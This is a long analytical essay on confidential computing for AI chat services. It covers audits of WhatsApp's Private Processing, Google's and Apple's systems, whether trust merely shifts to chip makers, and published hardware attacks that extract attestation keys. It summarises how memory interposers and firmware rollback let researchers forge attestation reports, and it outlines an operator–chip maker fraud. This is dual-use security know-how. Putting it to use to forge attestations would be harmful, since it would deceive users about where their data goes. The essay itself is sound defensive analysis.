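An insider could name X *model* and Y *z-notes*. The contents are still in the order X, Y, so the hash is the same, but the server now loads X as the model. Meta answered that these files cannot contain code that runs on the server and that its internal controls make the attack less feasible.

An insider could also train a model to write much longer answers whenever certain words appeared in a chat. Encryption hides the content of an answer but not its length, so somebody watching the network could tell which requests contained those words. Meta considers this a sophisticated attack that would reveal little about people the attacker could not identify. That is probably right, but outsiders can't check for such a model because Meta keeps its models private.

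### The limits of the reviews

Two firms audited WhatsApp's system, but the audit by Hess and colleagues did not cover all of it. They did not test physical attacks on the servers or review Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's log service, or the firmware of AMD and Nvidia. They also did not consider whether Meta might collude with Fastly or Cloudflare, or whether a chip maker might have planted a flaw. These limits are reasonable for four weeks' work, but they mean that the auditors took for granted most of what a sceptic would want verified.

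NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on WhatsApp followed on 27 August. The review took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025, nearly twice the time Trail of Bits spent, and the report had similar caveats. The code was still changing during the review, so the deployed version might differ. NCC Group did not examine the services and procedures of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or Nvidia either.

NCC Group reported 21 issues. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, both NCC Group and Trail of Bits found that Meta handed out the keys for the anonymous connection, which would have let it mark individual users, and both criticised the lack of freshness checks. Only NCC Group reported unnecessary network interfaces through which a compromised host might have extracted data, while Trail of Bits alone found the settings file and the missing GPU checks. If two competent teams each find serious flaws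 that the other doesn't report, a third team would probably find more.

Both firms urged Meta to make its builds fully reproducible. Until then, according to heise online's summary of their conclusions, users have to trust that the closed parts contain no back doors and that Meta isn't colluding with its partners.

The reviews are also getting old. Meta releases a new base image for its protected machines about once a week, so at that pace it has replaced the image some 90 times since Trail of Bits finished its February review. Some of the changes since then affect the privacy claims:

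- **Separate containers.** The application now runs in a container, a closed-off compartment that the protected machine loads when it starts. Hess and colleagues saw only a plan for this. They warned that a program that broke out of its container could make the machine report false measurements. They advised Meta to check each container against the log before loading it, which the white paper says the system now does.
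- **Direct connections.** In the system that Trail of Bits reviewed, every request went through Fastly. For some features, the phone now uses the relay only while Meta's system is choosing a server, then connects directly, which can reveal the user's network address to Meta. The white paper relies on random selection and limits on retries to prevent targeting.
- **Web searches.** The model can write a search query based on the conversation and send it, unencrypted, to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta allows up to five queries of 100 characters for each prompt, so as many as 500 characters can leave the protected machine. Users can read the queries afterwards and can turn searching off.

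The two firms concentrated on message summaries. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Meta had also announced Side Chat, which will let people ask its AI for private help during a conversation.

Public checking could cover the versions that came after the audits, and Meta has made some of it possible. Meta promises to release the programs behind the log entries to "eligible researchers", who can run them in conditions close to those of the real service. Omar therefore needs Meta's approval. Meta may also withhold a program, typically for up to 90 days and sometimes longer, when it contains a security fix that a supplier wants kept secret for a while. At the time of the last fix review, an image expired after three weeks, so a withheld image could enter service, handle people's messages and expire before any researcher had opened it.

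Hess and colleagues proposed a sensible way to fill this gap. If Meta can't release an image promptly, an independent reviewer should examine the changes and publish a signed opinion, which would serve until Omar could inspect the image himself. The reviewer would have good reason to be careful, because Omar could later expose any mistakes.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google relied more heavily on its auditor. Private AI Compute gives phones access to Gemini models in Google's data centres and aims to keep data as private as if it had never left the phone. The models run on processors that Google designs, so Google, like Apple, is both the operator and the maker of an essential chip.

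NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on this system came out on 11 November 2025. NCC Group (2025) assigned ten consultants, who worked for 100 person-days between April and September:

| Part of the work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Review of the overall architecture | 21 |
| Encryption and attestation between the front-end servers and the model servers | 20 |
| The relay that hides users' addresses, the T-Log system, limits on outgoing connections, and the front-end server's source code | 44 |
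| Preparing the public report | 15 |

The third row covers four components, with an average of 11 days for each. In that time, specialists can find design errors and many coding mistakes, but they could not have read everything that handles a user's data. NCC Group says it reviewed selected aspects of the system.

Google's technical brief has a short passage on outside verification. For the initial release, Google cites an outside auditor's finding that the design meets strict privacy and security rules. Google plans to add further transparency and attestation, which would allow "deeper independent verifiability".

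Validating a design provides much less assurance than verifying a server. The WhatsApp review found that the design included GPU attestation but the software didn't perform it. NCC Group also examined parts of Google's code, so its work went further than the brief's sentence suggests. But its findings describe the components it saw in 2025, and a user in 2026 needs to know what is running today. At launch, Google asked the public to rely mainly on NCC Group's account.

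### An accountant's opinion and a promise of source code

EY's report on Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a SOC 3 report, a short public statement of an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's controls worked. A control might be a rule that two teams must check each new server. EY's examination covered a full year, whereas Trail of Bits' review at Meta covered four weeks. An examination like EY's should therefore catch lapses that a review like the one at Meta would miss, such as staff following a procedure in February but forgetting it by June.

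A SOC 3 report leaves out the detailed tests and results, so EY's readers learn only that the controls were effective. Readers of the Trail of Bits report can see each flaw, judge how serious it was and decide whether they accept Meta's reply. The missing detail matters less for Apple than it would for Google, because Omar can also download and study Apple's server software. EY's opinion is most useful on what he can't examine himself, such as how Apple checks servers on arrival.

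In September 2026, Cohere instead promised to publish the software that runs the models in Model Vault, its encrypted service. To show that the service runs the published code, Cohere would also have to provide exact build instructions and a measurement to compare with. Most of the deployments in Wilde and colleagues' study fell short at this step.

| Service | Whose word supports it | What people outside the company can examine |
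|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | EY, on a year of controls | The log, every server release within 90 days, some source code, the phone's software |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Trail of Bits and NCC Group, on early 2025 | The log and the app; server programs if Meta considers the researcher eligible |
| Cohere Model Vault | Cohere, plus Intel's verification service on Intel machines | Attestation reports, for customers; source code promised |
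| Google Private AI Compute | NCC Group, on selected parts in 2025 | At launch, mainly the published review |

Apple comes closest to public auditability, though its builds aren't reproducible either. WhatsApp has the most informative audits, which made the service safer for everyone who uses it. But a detailed audit can't substitute for access to the software, because each new release makes the audit less relevant.

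### Whether private messages belong there at all

Some critics think that better auditing would not be enough. In September 2026, Portnoy and Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that secure messaging and AI remain in conflict despite TEEs. A year earlier, dkg had criticised WhatsApp's system in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, arguing that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially when the adversary is as powerful as Meta. In dkg's view, people who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices.

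The objection is strongest when the comparison is with ordinary WhatsApp messages. With end-to-end encryption, the privacy of Ruth's message depends on sound cryptography and trustworthy software on the group's phones. Once Lena asks for a summary, it also depends on AMD, Nvidia, server images that nobody outside Meta can rebuild, and Meta's partners remaining independent of the company. If the model searches the web, Ruth's privacy also depends on what the model puts in the query.

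Ruth also did not make the request. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting lets people keep their messages out of AI features. It helps Ruth only if she knows about it and someone turns it on before Lena asks.

Meta says in its white paper that Private Processing is meant to "preserve the same level of privacy" as end-to-end encryption and processing on the phone. The audits don't support that. Both auditing firms concluded that the system depends on trust assumptions that end-to-end encryption doesn't need, and both found ways for insiders to get around the protection.

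The system improves privacy for tasks that a phone can't perform and end-to-end encryption can't cover. It is optional, and the app shows when it is in use. This modest defence is the companies' best reply, because many people will use AI on their messages whatever the critics advise. If Lena would otherwise paste the whole conversation into an ordinary chatbot, whose operator can read and keep it, Private Processing protects Ruth far better. Lena also already trusts Meta to write an app that doesn't copy her messages, and she would have to keep trusting it even if the AI ran on her phone.

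Which answer matters depends on what people would do without the feature. The modest answer is persuasive for a busy group of friends. A journalist talking to a source should keep the feature off, because they chose an encrypted app so that no company's servers would handle the text. The modest answer will also cover fewer cases as phones become able to run good enough models, and summarising a few dozen messages is likely to be among the first tasks they can do themselves.

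## The argument that trust only moves to the chip maker

Lena's request for a summary made Ruth's privacy depend on AMD and Nvidia, which neither of them has ever dealt with. Sceptics think confidential computing always works this way. People no longer have to trust the company that runs the server, but they have to trust the company that designed the processor, which outsiders can't check either.

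### What a chip maker has to get right

Ruth's chatbot runs on an AMD processor, and her app treats AMD's signature as proof of what the machine is running. That is safe only if AMD does all of the following:

- It guards its certifying keys. Eisoldt and colleagues describe a chain in which AMD's private root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the key of each chip. Anyone who copies one of these private keys can produce reports that Ruth's app will accept.
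- It sells the chip it describes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how countries could check each other's compliance using hardware they don't trust, splits this into two conditions. The design must contain no back doors, and the manufactured chip must match the design.
- It writes honest firmware and microcode. (Microcode is the layer of built-in instructions that tells the circuits how to carry out a program's commands.) AMD can also change the behaviour of chips it has already sold by signing an update.
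- It admits known flaws. Ruth's app can reject unsafe firmware only if AMD has said which versions are unsafe.
- It resists governments that want it to misuse any of these powers, or at least tells its customers.

Chip makers have not always managed the fourth. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026) reports that in 2022 some vulnerable machines still passed attestation as trusted months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

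Trusting a chip maker also means trusting more than one party. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, cites a warning that when manufacturing is outsourced, one malicious employee is enough to compromise a component used in many products. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) adds that the companies that assemble and install the machines must be trusted too.

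Confidential computing offers no protection if trust in the chip maker is misplaced. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, lists possible attackers, including the manufacturer, its suppliers and anyone powerful enough to coerce them. It notes that the technology is not designed to withstand any of these attackers.

### The argument in three steps

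The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Every attestation ends in the chip maker's signature.
2. Outsiders cannot audit what lies beneath that signature.
3. Trust that nobody can audit is no better placed in one company than in another.

Attestation therefore changes only whom Ruth trusts.

Versions of the first two steps are common. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that "nothing prevents the issuance of valid attestations" from a process that a manufacturer and a spy agency have set up together. An online commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Private AI Compute Enables Google Inference with Hardware Isolation* says the manufacturer "holds the keys and could, if compelled or willing, share access". Germany's data protection authorities, in DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), say that the technology lacks its promised effect for anyone who does not trust the promises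 of manufacturers or operators. The Swiss federal cybersecurity office, in BACS's *Technologiebetrachtung Confidential Computing* (2025), says that customers become less dependent on the cloud provider but newly dependent on the supplier of the TEE.

The third step, the claim that the new dependence is as bad as the old one, is rarer. The German and Swiss authorities both recommend using the technology, which would make little sense if they believed it. Without this step, the argument shows that Ruth has to trust AMD, but it doesn't show that she is no better off.

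### Whose signature comes last

On AMD and Intel hardware, the chip maker's signature is hard to avoid. *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (2022) argues that some trust of this kind is unavoidable, because whoever controls a machine can try to fool a remote verifier by attacking the root of trust. The user must therefore trust the program, the root of trust, and the vendor that certifies its reports.

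Even designs that remove other parties from the chain of trust, such as those of Imamura and Arko and Asad, still require trust in the chip maker. Bellemare hopes that future chips will derive their keys from tiny physical irregularities that even the manufacturer can't predict, but presents this as a research programme.

The first step is incomplete, because users often depend on other companies' signatures as well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, identifies these signatures for the big cloud hosts. On Microsoft's machines, AMD or Intel signs the evidence, and Microsoft also certifies a key for the virtual TPM. Google's managed service, Confidential Space, gives customers a token signed by Google.

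### How much outsiders can learn about a chip

Outsiders can read some of the software that the attestation signature relies on. Intel publishes the source code of its TDX module and AMD publishes that of its SEV firmware, although *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* found that AMD's code lacked even basic documentation. Microcode and circuit designs remain secret. Official certification doesn't make up for this secrecy. ANSSI reported in October 2025 that none of the main platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the usual international scheme for certifying security products, and that the scheme had no set of requirements for confidential computing.

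Outsiders have still found serious faults in the parts that chip makers keep secret. In February 2025, Google researchers revealed that AMD's processors checked microcode updates with an insecure hash function, which let an attacker load malicious microcode that could defeat SEV-SNP. Unmitigated Risk counts more than 50 distinct published attacks on TEEs since 2017.

This kind of research can show that a chip is unsafe, but not that it is safe. It is also better at finding accidental flaws than deliberate ones. Researchers can find a weak hash function if they look in the right place, but a chip with a back door that opens only for a secret value will behave normally in any test that doesn't use that value. Inspecting a random sample of chips would miss one altered for a particular customer. And if AMD has kept a copy of a chip's key, taking the chip apart won't reveal it, because the copy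 is stored elsewhere.

So the second step is right on the point that matters, which is that nobody outside AMD can confirm that AMD has done what Ruth needs it to do.

### Why it matters that two companies are involved

The third step is the weak one. Suppose Ruth's landlord has a key to her flat, so she has the lock changed. The locksmith may have kept a copy of the new key, and she can't check. But the locksmith has no particular reason to enter her flat, and the landlord, who might have a reason, no longer has a key. Ruth is safer, although she can't audit either of them.

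The chatbot's operator and AMD are in similar positions. The operator controls the server and receives Ruth's messages, but doesn't have a certified key that it could use to forge a report. AMD could produce such a key, but Ruth's messages don't pass through its hands. To cheat her, they would have to work together:

1. AMD certifies a signing key that exists outside any chip and gives it to the operator.
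2. The operator sets up an ordinary server that copies every question, and uses the key to sign a report containing the measurement Ruth's app expects, 5c1e.
3. The operator sends Ruth's connection to that server, and every check in her app succeeds.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues base their defence of confidential computing on the claim that a compute provider and a hardware manufacturer "would have to collude" to break its guarantees. Half of the paper's authors work at Google, which sells confidential computing. But ANSSI, which is much more critical of the technology, also says that in the ideal case the customer need not trust the cloud provider, "assuming it does not collude with the Manufacturer". BACS thinks that such collusion would be hard to arrange and even harder to keep secret.

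*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that collusion would let the two companies put a fake TEE into service, but wouldn't necessarily let them decrypt the data inside a genuine one that is already running.

Trask and colleagues also argue that an operator can't use the closed firmware and microcode to target a particular victim, because both are identical for every user of the hardware. AMD would be risking its whole business to see one person's blood test, since a back door would be in every processor of that type, and banks, governments and AMD's competitors would all have a chance to discover it.

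This is a good reason to doubt that AMD would put a crude back door in all its chips, but it doesn't rule out targeting one customer. In the three-step fraud above, AMD doesn't change the shared firmware. The fraud needs only one false key, which the operator can use on Ruth alone. A back door in every chip could also be used against only one customer. The closed layer also wasn't always identical in practice, since the flaw Google found let an attacker load different microcode on a particular machine.

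### When nobody has to collude

The collusion reply works if the two companies would have to agree to cheat. There are at least three situations in which they wouldn't.

A government with power over both companies could secretly order each of them to cooperate. The companies wouldn't have to approach each other, and a legal ban on discussing the orders would provide the secrecy that BACS considers so difficult to achieve. The Ritual post describes how this could work in the United States. The operator would give the government access to the machine's surroundings and network traffic, and the chip maker would hand over the keys. The government would need both the access and the keys. The post notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to reveal the demand.

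That number is weak evidence about chips, because a demand for records is very different from an order to surrender a signing key. The post also describes the chip maker's part in the scenario as speculative. But chip makers could surrender some secrets, such as the certifying keys that Intel can derive and the secrets behind AMD's keys for cloud companies.

Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* argues that a 2024 change to US surveillance law extended it to hardware manufacturers, so the government could secretly compel Intel and AMD to cooperate. An earlier guest post published by a cloud software foundation, CNCF (2023), argued that confidential computing fails to protect data against US legal demands.

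The Ritual post also quotes a more hopeful view from Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze thinks the technology is a poor way to remove the need to trust the host. In Glaze's view, its purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive", and a company that ordered its staff to steal from customers could lose its business if one employee blew the whistle. This argument is persuasive for routine demands for data, because faking an attested server takes far more work than copying a database. It is less reassuring for someone a government badly wants to watch.

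If Ruth's chatbot company and its servers are in France, a US order might reach AMD but not the operator. The US government would then need another way to redirect her connection, and the need for two parties would again protect her.

An operator who buys a stolen key can also carry out the fraud without AMD's knowledge. Trask and colleagues accept that the root of trust is broken if a chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certifying keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that revoking stolen keys keeps them from becoming a permanent weakness, but AMD can revoke only the keys it knows were stolen.

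Finally, the hardware may have an unintended flaw. One example is ÆPIC Leak, a mistake in the microcode of Intel processors. When software read certain undefined addresses belonging to the part of the processor that handles interrupts, the processor failed to clear old data from an internal register. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, an attacker could, with software alone, use that data to extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations.

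The operator is well placed to exploit such a flaw because it controls the software around the TEE. The closed layer is the same for every customer, so one mistake in it can expose many of them at once. They also all benefit when somebody finds the mistake and the chip maker fixes it.

### A model with invented numbers

A small model with invented numbers helps show how much these possibilities matter. Let O be the event that the chatbot company, which runs the service and writes its software, tries to read Ruth's data. Without attestation, an attempt succeeds, so her risk is P(O) = 0.05.

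With attestation, the company also needs one of three things:

- V: the chip maker helps, whether willingly or under orders. The chance of this, if the company tries, is 0.01.
- F: the hardware has a flaw that the company can use. The chance is 0.1.
- S: the attested software leaks the data. The chance is 0.05 if outsiders can audit the software.

If the three are independent once the company tries, the chance that all of them fail to help it is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.85. Ruth's risk is then

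P(O and (V or F or S)) = 0.05 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.008

Attestation has reduced her risk from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 130, even though she can't audit AMD, so the third step of the sceptical argument fails in this example. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Situation | Risk to Ruth's data |
|---|---|
| No attestation | 0.050 |
| Attestation with software that outsiders can audit | 0.008 |
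| The same, but the chip maker never helps | 0.007 |
| The same, but the hardware has no usable flaw | 0.003 |
| The same, but a fifth of attempts follow legal orders that also bind the chip maker | 0.016 |
| Attestation with software that nobody outside can audit | 0.050 |

With these numbers, a perfectly loyal chip maker would barely reduce Ruth's remaining risk, while flawless hardware would cut it by more than half. Legal orders matter more, because they make the company's attempt and the chip maker's help happen together. The fifth row is pessimistic because it assumes that every such order succeeds.

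The last row is the most important. If nobody outside can examine the software, the company can write a program that copies Ruth's data. S is then certain whenever O happens, and the risk goes back to 0.05, even if AMD is completely honest.

Wilde and colleagues say TEEs are meant to shift trust from developers to code, but this fails if outsiders can't tell what the code does. ANSSI says that users can never meaningfully attest a "confidential service" that a cloud provider runs for them, and that they should treat it with the same caution as an ordinary service. "Never" is too strong, since Apple publishes its server software and its phones check each server against the published list. But ANSSI's advice is sound for services whose providers publish neither the software nor a way to check it.

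The model so far leaves out people other than the operator. Suppose the chatbot runs on many machines that share a decryption key, and any new machine can get the key by presenting a valid attestation report. A criminal with a stolen AMD signing key could forge a report, join the group and receive the shared key. If the operator admitted only machines it recognised, the stolen AMD key would not be enough to join.

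If this adds an independent risk of 0.002, the total for auditable software rises to about 0.010, still far below 0.05. For software that nobody can audit, it rises to about 0.052, slightly worse than having no attestation, because Ruth still has to trust the operator as much as before and now has to trust the chip maker as well. The operator can avoid the extra risk by requiring attestation in addition to its usual checks.

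The model simplifies by treating the company's temptation as fixed. A public log might discourage the company from trying. But Ruth might see the word "confidential" and send a blood test she would otherwise have kept to herself.

It also applies only to an operator that writes the software. A chatbot company that rents its machines knows what its own program does, and attestation can protect that program from the cloud host even if the public can't read the code. The protection is weaker where the host supplies closed firmware that runs inside the TEE, because the host has then written part of the attested software. The last row of the table then applies to the host too.

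### When the operator makes the chip

The collusion reply assumes that the operator and the chip maker are separate companies. At Apple, Google and Amazon, they sometimes aren't.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the clearest case, at least on the servers that use Apple's own chips. If Apple as a company decided to read someone's requests, it could certify a false machine without anyone else's help. In the model, V would be certain whenever O happened, so the risk would be 0.05 again.

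Google's Private AI Compute mixes the two arrangements. According to InfoQ, AMD's technology protects the confidential virtual machines that run the front-end services, and Google has extended its own security architecture to its AI processors, called TPUs. Google might need AMD's help to forge a report about the AMD machines, but not to misuse the TPUs, where the Gemini models process people's requests.

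Amazon's Nitro system requires customers to trust Amazon for everything. The Ritual post notes that only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation, and that Nitro lacks the memory encryption found in Intel's and AMD's designs, so it does not protect against an Amazon insider with access to the hardware. The post still considers it the cleanest model of the three big cloud hosts for customers who accept that they have to trust the host, because they have only one signature chain to check. Unmitigated Risk praises the design because Amazon built it for the cloud and its enclaves have no permanent storage or network access of their own.

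Each of these systems still offers some protection, because people within the operator can act without its approval. Suppose the 0.05 chance that someone at the company tries to read Ruth's data is made up of a 0.01 chance that the company as a whole decides to do it and a 0.04 chance that employees or intruders try on their own. Those acting on their own can't order the chip division to help. If the company always succeeds and the others still have a 0.15 chance of success, her risk is 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.15, or about 0.016. That is about twice the risk with a separate chip maker, but a third of the risk without attestation. DSK takes a similar view of cloud computing in general. It values confidential computing as protection against other customers and individual insiders, but presumes that the cloud operator itself can still access the data.

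## Forged attestations and who holds the machine

Ruth's app accepts an attestation report because a certified key signed it. The collusion reply depends on an operator being unable to get such a key without the chip maker's help. In autumn 2025, university researchers extracted keys from Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. In May 2026, two researchers reported that software alone was enough to forge attestations on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips.

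### Three attacks on server memory

A server's processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules and encrypts a TEE's data before sending it there. In three attacks published in September and October 2025, researchers placed an *interposer*, a small circuit board, between the processor and the memory. According to Intel (2025), the WireTap board only read the encrypted traffic, while the Battering RAM board redirected memory addresses to the wrong place. TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to newer servers.

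| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon; AMD servers with the same type of memory (DDR4) | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 |
| What the researchers obtained | A key that signs SGX attestation reports | Access to memory that SGX protects; a way to corrupt or replay memory that SEV-SNP protects | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from software in an AMD confidential virtual machine |
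| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Physical, under 45 minutes | Physical | Physical, about 15 minutes |

The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the post by an employee of Ritual. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, one of the two universities that developed the attack.

All three attacks exploit a compromise in how server chips encrypt memory. Under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory traffic can't read it directly but can see when a value repeats, which can reveal a secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's older design for personal computers. That design could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version protects up to 1 TB. A large AI model needs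 far more than 512 MB, so a chatbot company can't simply return to the older design.

Chuang and colleagues watched memory traffic using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier researchers had estimated that this cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often dismissed such attacks as practical only in well-equipped laboratories.

On Intel machines, the researchers obtained the Provisioning Certification Key, which each machine uses to certify its own attestation keys. Whoever holds it can sign a report for any software on any computer. The researchers signed a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification. They also presented an Nvidia GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run a language model chat program without protection while passing Nvidia's confidential computing check. The Hacker News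 (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that a stolen key "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

The result for AMD was narrower. Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them, but AMD's signing key stays inside its security processor. TEE.fail instead took signing keys from encryption software running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had recently added a feature that hides the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still observe the encrypted data on the memory wires. A company with a suitable AMD server could probably run the genuine chatbot, take its private key the same way and read Ruth's question.

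### Keys from machines certified as up to date

When Intel certifies a machine, it also rates the machine's security status, and the best rating is "UpToDate". TEE.fail took its key from a machine with this rating, and verifiers gave the nonsense report the same rating.

The chip maker can't fix this flaw in the usual way, by releasing new firmware so that Ruth's app can refuse reports from machines that haven't installed it. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption on current processors. A machine with every available fix is still vulnerable, and its attestation reports look the same before and after someone copies its key.

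The attacker also doesn't need to touch the machine that normally serves Ruth. Suppose her chatbot ran on Intel processors in a well-guarded data centre. The company that runs the chatbot could buy another Intel server, keep it in an office and extract its key. It could then send Ruth's connection to an ordinary computer that copies her questions, and use the key to sign a report containing the measurement her app expects. The data centre's guards couldn't prevent this, because her app accepts any genuine Intel machine, wherever it is.

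In the model with invented numbers, a dishonest chatbot company had a 0.1 chance of finding a hardware flaw it could use. The chance may be closer to 0.9 for a company able and willing to open a server. At 0.9, Ruth's risk rises from about 0.008 to 0.045, almost as high as without attestation, even if outsiders have audited every line of the chatbot's code.

### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD responded to all three attacks by saying they don't claim to protect against someone who can physically tamper with the server, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

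Intel says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access to the machine and no protection against altered or replayed data, a limitation it published in 2021. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it doesn't plan any mitigations.

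In practice, both companies do somewhat more than this. Intel points to an optional integrity check on its newer server processors that can help against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's current firmware checks for misdirected memory addresses when a server starts, and the attestation report shows whether that check was completed. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes, released in December 2025, for another flaw that requires physical access to exploit. But a start-up check doesn't catch Battering RAM, because the attack's board behaves normally during start-up and turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch", according to its inventors (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

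*AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), sets out the assumption behind the companies' position. In its security model, AMD distrusts the cloud host as the operator of the hypervisor but trusts it not to attack the hardware. In today's clouds, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and holds the hardware. The primer argues that the interposer attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the model.

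Excluding physical attacks is a defensible way to limit what a chip has to do, but it is hard to reconcile with how the industry describes the product. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects a TEE to keep out people with physical access, except in prolonged invasive attacks, and 15 minutes is not prolonged. The exclusion also leaves customers responsible for assessing physical security. Intel advises them to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show who has the machine.

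### AMD's versioned keys

Some attacks need no physical access. Each chip with AMD's SEV had one permanent signing key, so an attacker could install an old, flawed version of the firmware, take the key and sign reports that appeared to come from the newest version. Updating the firmware didn't help, because the key stayed the same. AMD designed SEV's successor, SEV-SNP, to recover from flaws in its own firmware, which SEV could not do.

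SEV-SNP gives each firmware version its own key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the chip derives these keys from a root secret that is unique to it. Versions run from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the key for version *v* is

k(v) = the root secret, hashed 255 − v times

For version 4, the chip hashes the root secret 251 times, and for version 3, it hashes it 252 times. Firmware with version 4's key can therefore compute version 3's key by hashing once more:

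k(3) = hash( k(4) )

AMD allows this so that updated firmware can still support attestation for an older version. Nobody knows a feasible way to go in the other direction, because that would mean reversing the hash.

Suppose someone finds a flaw in version 3 and steals its key. The attacker can then forge reports for versions 0 to 3. Once AMD releases version 4 and Ruth's app stops accepting anything older, the stolen key no longer works against her. The attacker can still install version 3 on a machine, but that machine can't then sign reports as version 4.

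(The real chip does this for three layers in turn: the program that starts the security processor, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. Each layer has its own version number and its own chain of hashes, and the result for one layer is the starting point for the next.)

The design is good, and other safeguards depend on it. For example, WhatsApp's app now checks the firmware's version against AMD's certificate, which works only if old firmware can't obtain the new version's key. Both the design and those safeguards depend on the root secret staying secret, because the formula for version 255 involves no hashing and gives the root secret itself.

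### How the root secret leaked

Shen and Qin obtained the root secret on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. With it they could compute the key for every firmware version and forge valid reports, even for firmware AMD had not yet released.

The attack assumes control of all the software on the host and the ability to replace its firmware, but it doesn't require opening the server. SEV-SNP is meant to withstand an attacker with that much control, so AMD can't place this result outside its threat model the way it did with TEE.fail.

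The attack combined two weaknesses. One was a flaw in old firmware that AMD had disclosed in 2021, when it released a fixed version with a higher version number. Shen and Qin agree that this fix was cryptographically sound. An attacker could go back to the flawed firmware, but would get only the keys for that version. The other was a new weakness in how the chip protects its root secret, from which it derives every key. This weakness let the researchers use their control of the old firmware to obtain that secret.

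The researchers reported the firmware attack to AMD in January 2026 and the leak of the root secret in April. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, covers only the firmware attack. It describes the attack as a legacy one that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on modern firmware. AMD told the researchers that its internal expert saw no need to act on the root secret leak, because an attacker would first have to exploit the firmware flaw, which AMD had already disclosed.

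AMD introduced versioned keys so that a flaw in an old firmware version would not endanger reports about a new one, a purpose this reply overlooks. An operator can put the old firmware back, since the code that loads it is permanently built into the chip and doesn't refuse old versions. The operator can then extract the root secret and sign reports that appear to come from the latest firmware.

The claim that an SEV-SNP platform can't misreport its firmware version therefore doesn't hold for Milan chips. In a primer published after the disclosure, Asad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers extracted the root secret from those chips and could forge reports. WhatsApp's improved check would not catch such a forgery, because AMD's certificate for the newest firmware version would match the signature. Checking the chip against Meta's public list of its processors could still expose a forgery,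 but only if the chip isn't Meta's.

Shen and Qin found that the two later AMD generations they examined have an extra check that blocks the firmware attack, and they did not extract a root secret from either. Because their method is public, an app that handles sensitive data should refuse all Milan processors.

### Auditing a chip by attacking it

Attacks by independent researchers are the closest thing to a public audit of closed hardware. Shen and Qin partly audited AMD's chips, which sceptics argue nobody outside the chip maker can do. AMD publishes nothing about how its chips protect the root secret, so Shen and Qin worked it out from the firmware and from experiments, and found a serious mistake.

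Published attacks are a slow kind of audit. The firmware flaw had been public since 2021, but AMD's bulletin gave so little detail that nobody outside the company showed how to exploit it until 2026. Customers who relied on Milan's versioned keys in the meantime had a weaker guarantee than they thought, and they can't know whether someone else had found the same weakness and kept quiet.

Access to source code helps researchers find flaws. AMD published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, and Shen and Qin report that another researcher then found several mistakes in it, including typing errors and missing input checks. Attackers can still miss a flaw that others find later. The TEE.fail researchers did not obtain AMD's attestation key, but Shen and Qin obtained the equivalent on older chips by another method.

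Intel said in 2021 that its encryption would not stop a physical attacker, but customers who read that statement might reasonably have thought that only a government or a large laboratory could afford the equipment. By the end of October 2025, the interposer attacks had shown that attackers with smaller budgets could afford it too.

### Four ways to show who has the machine

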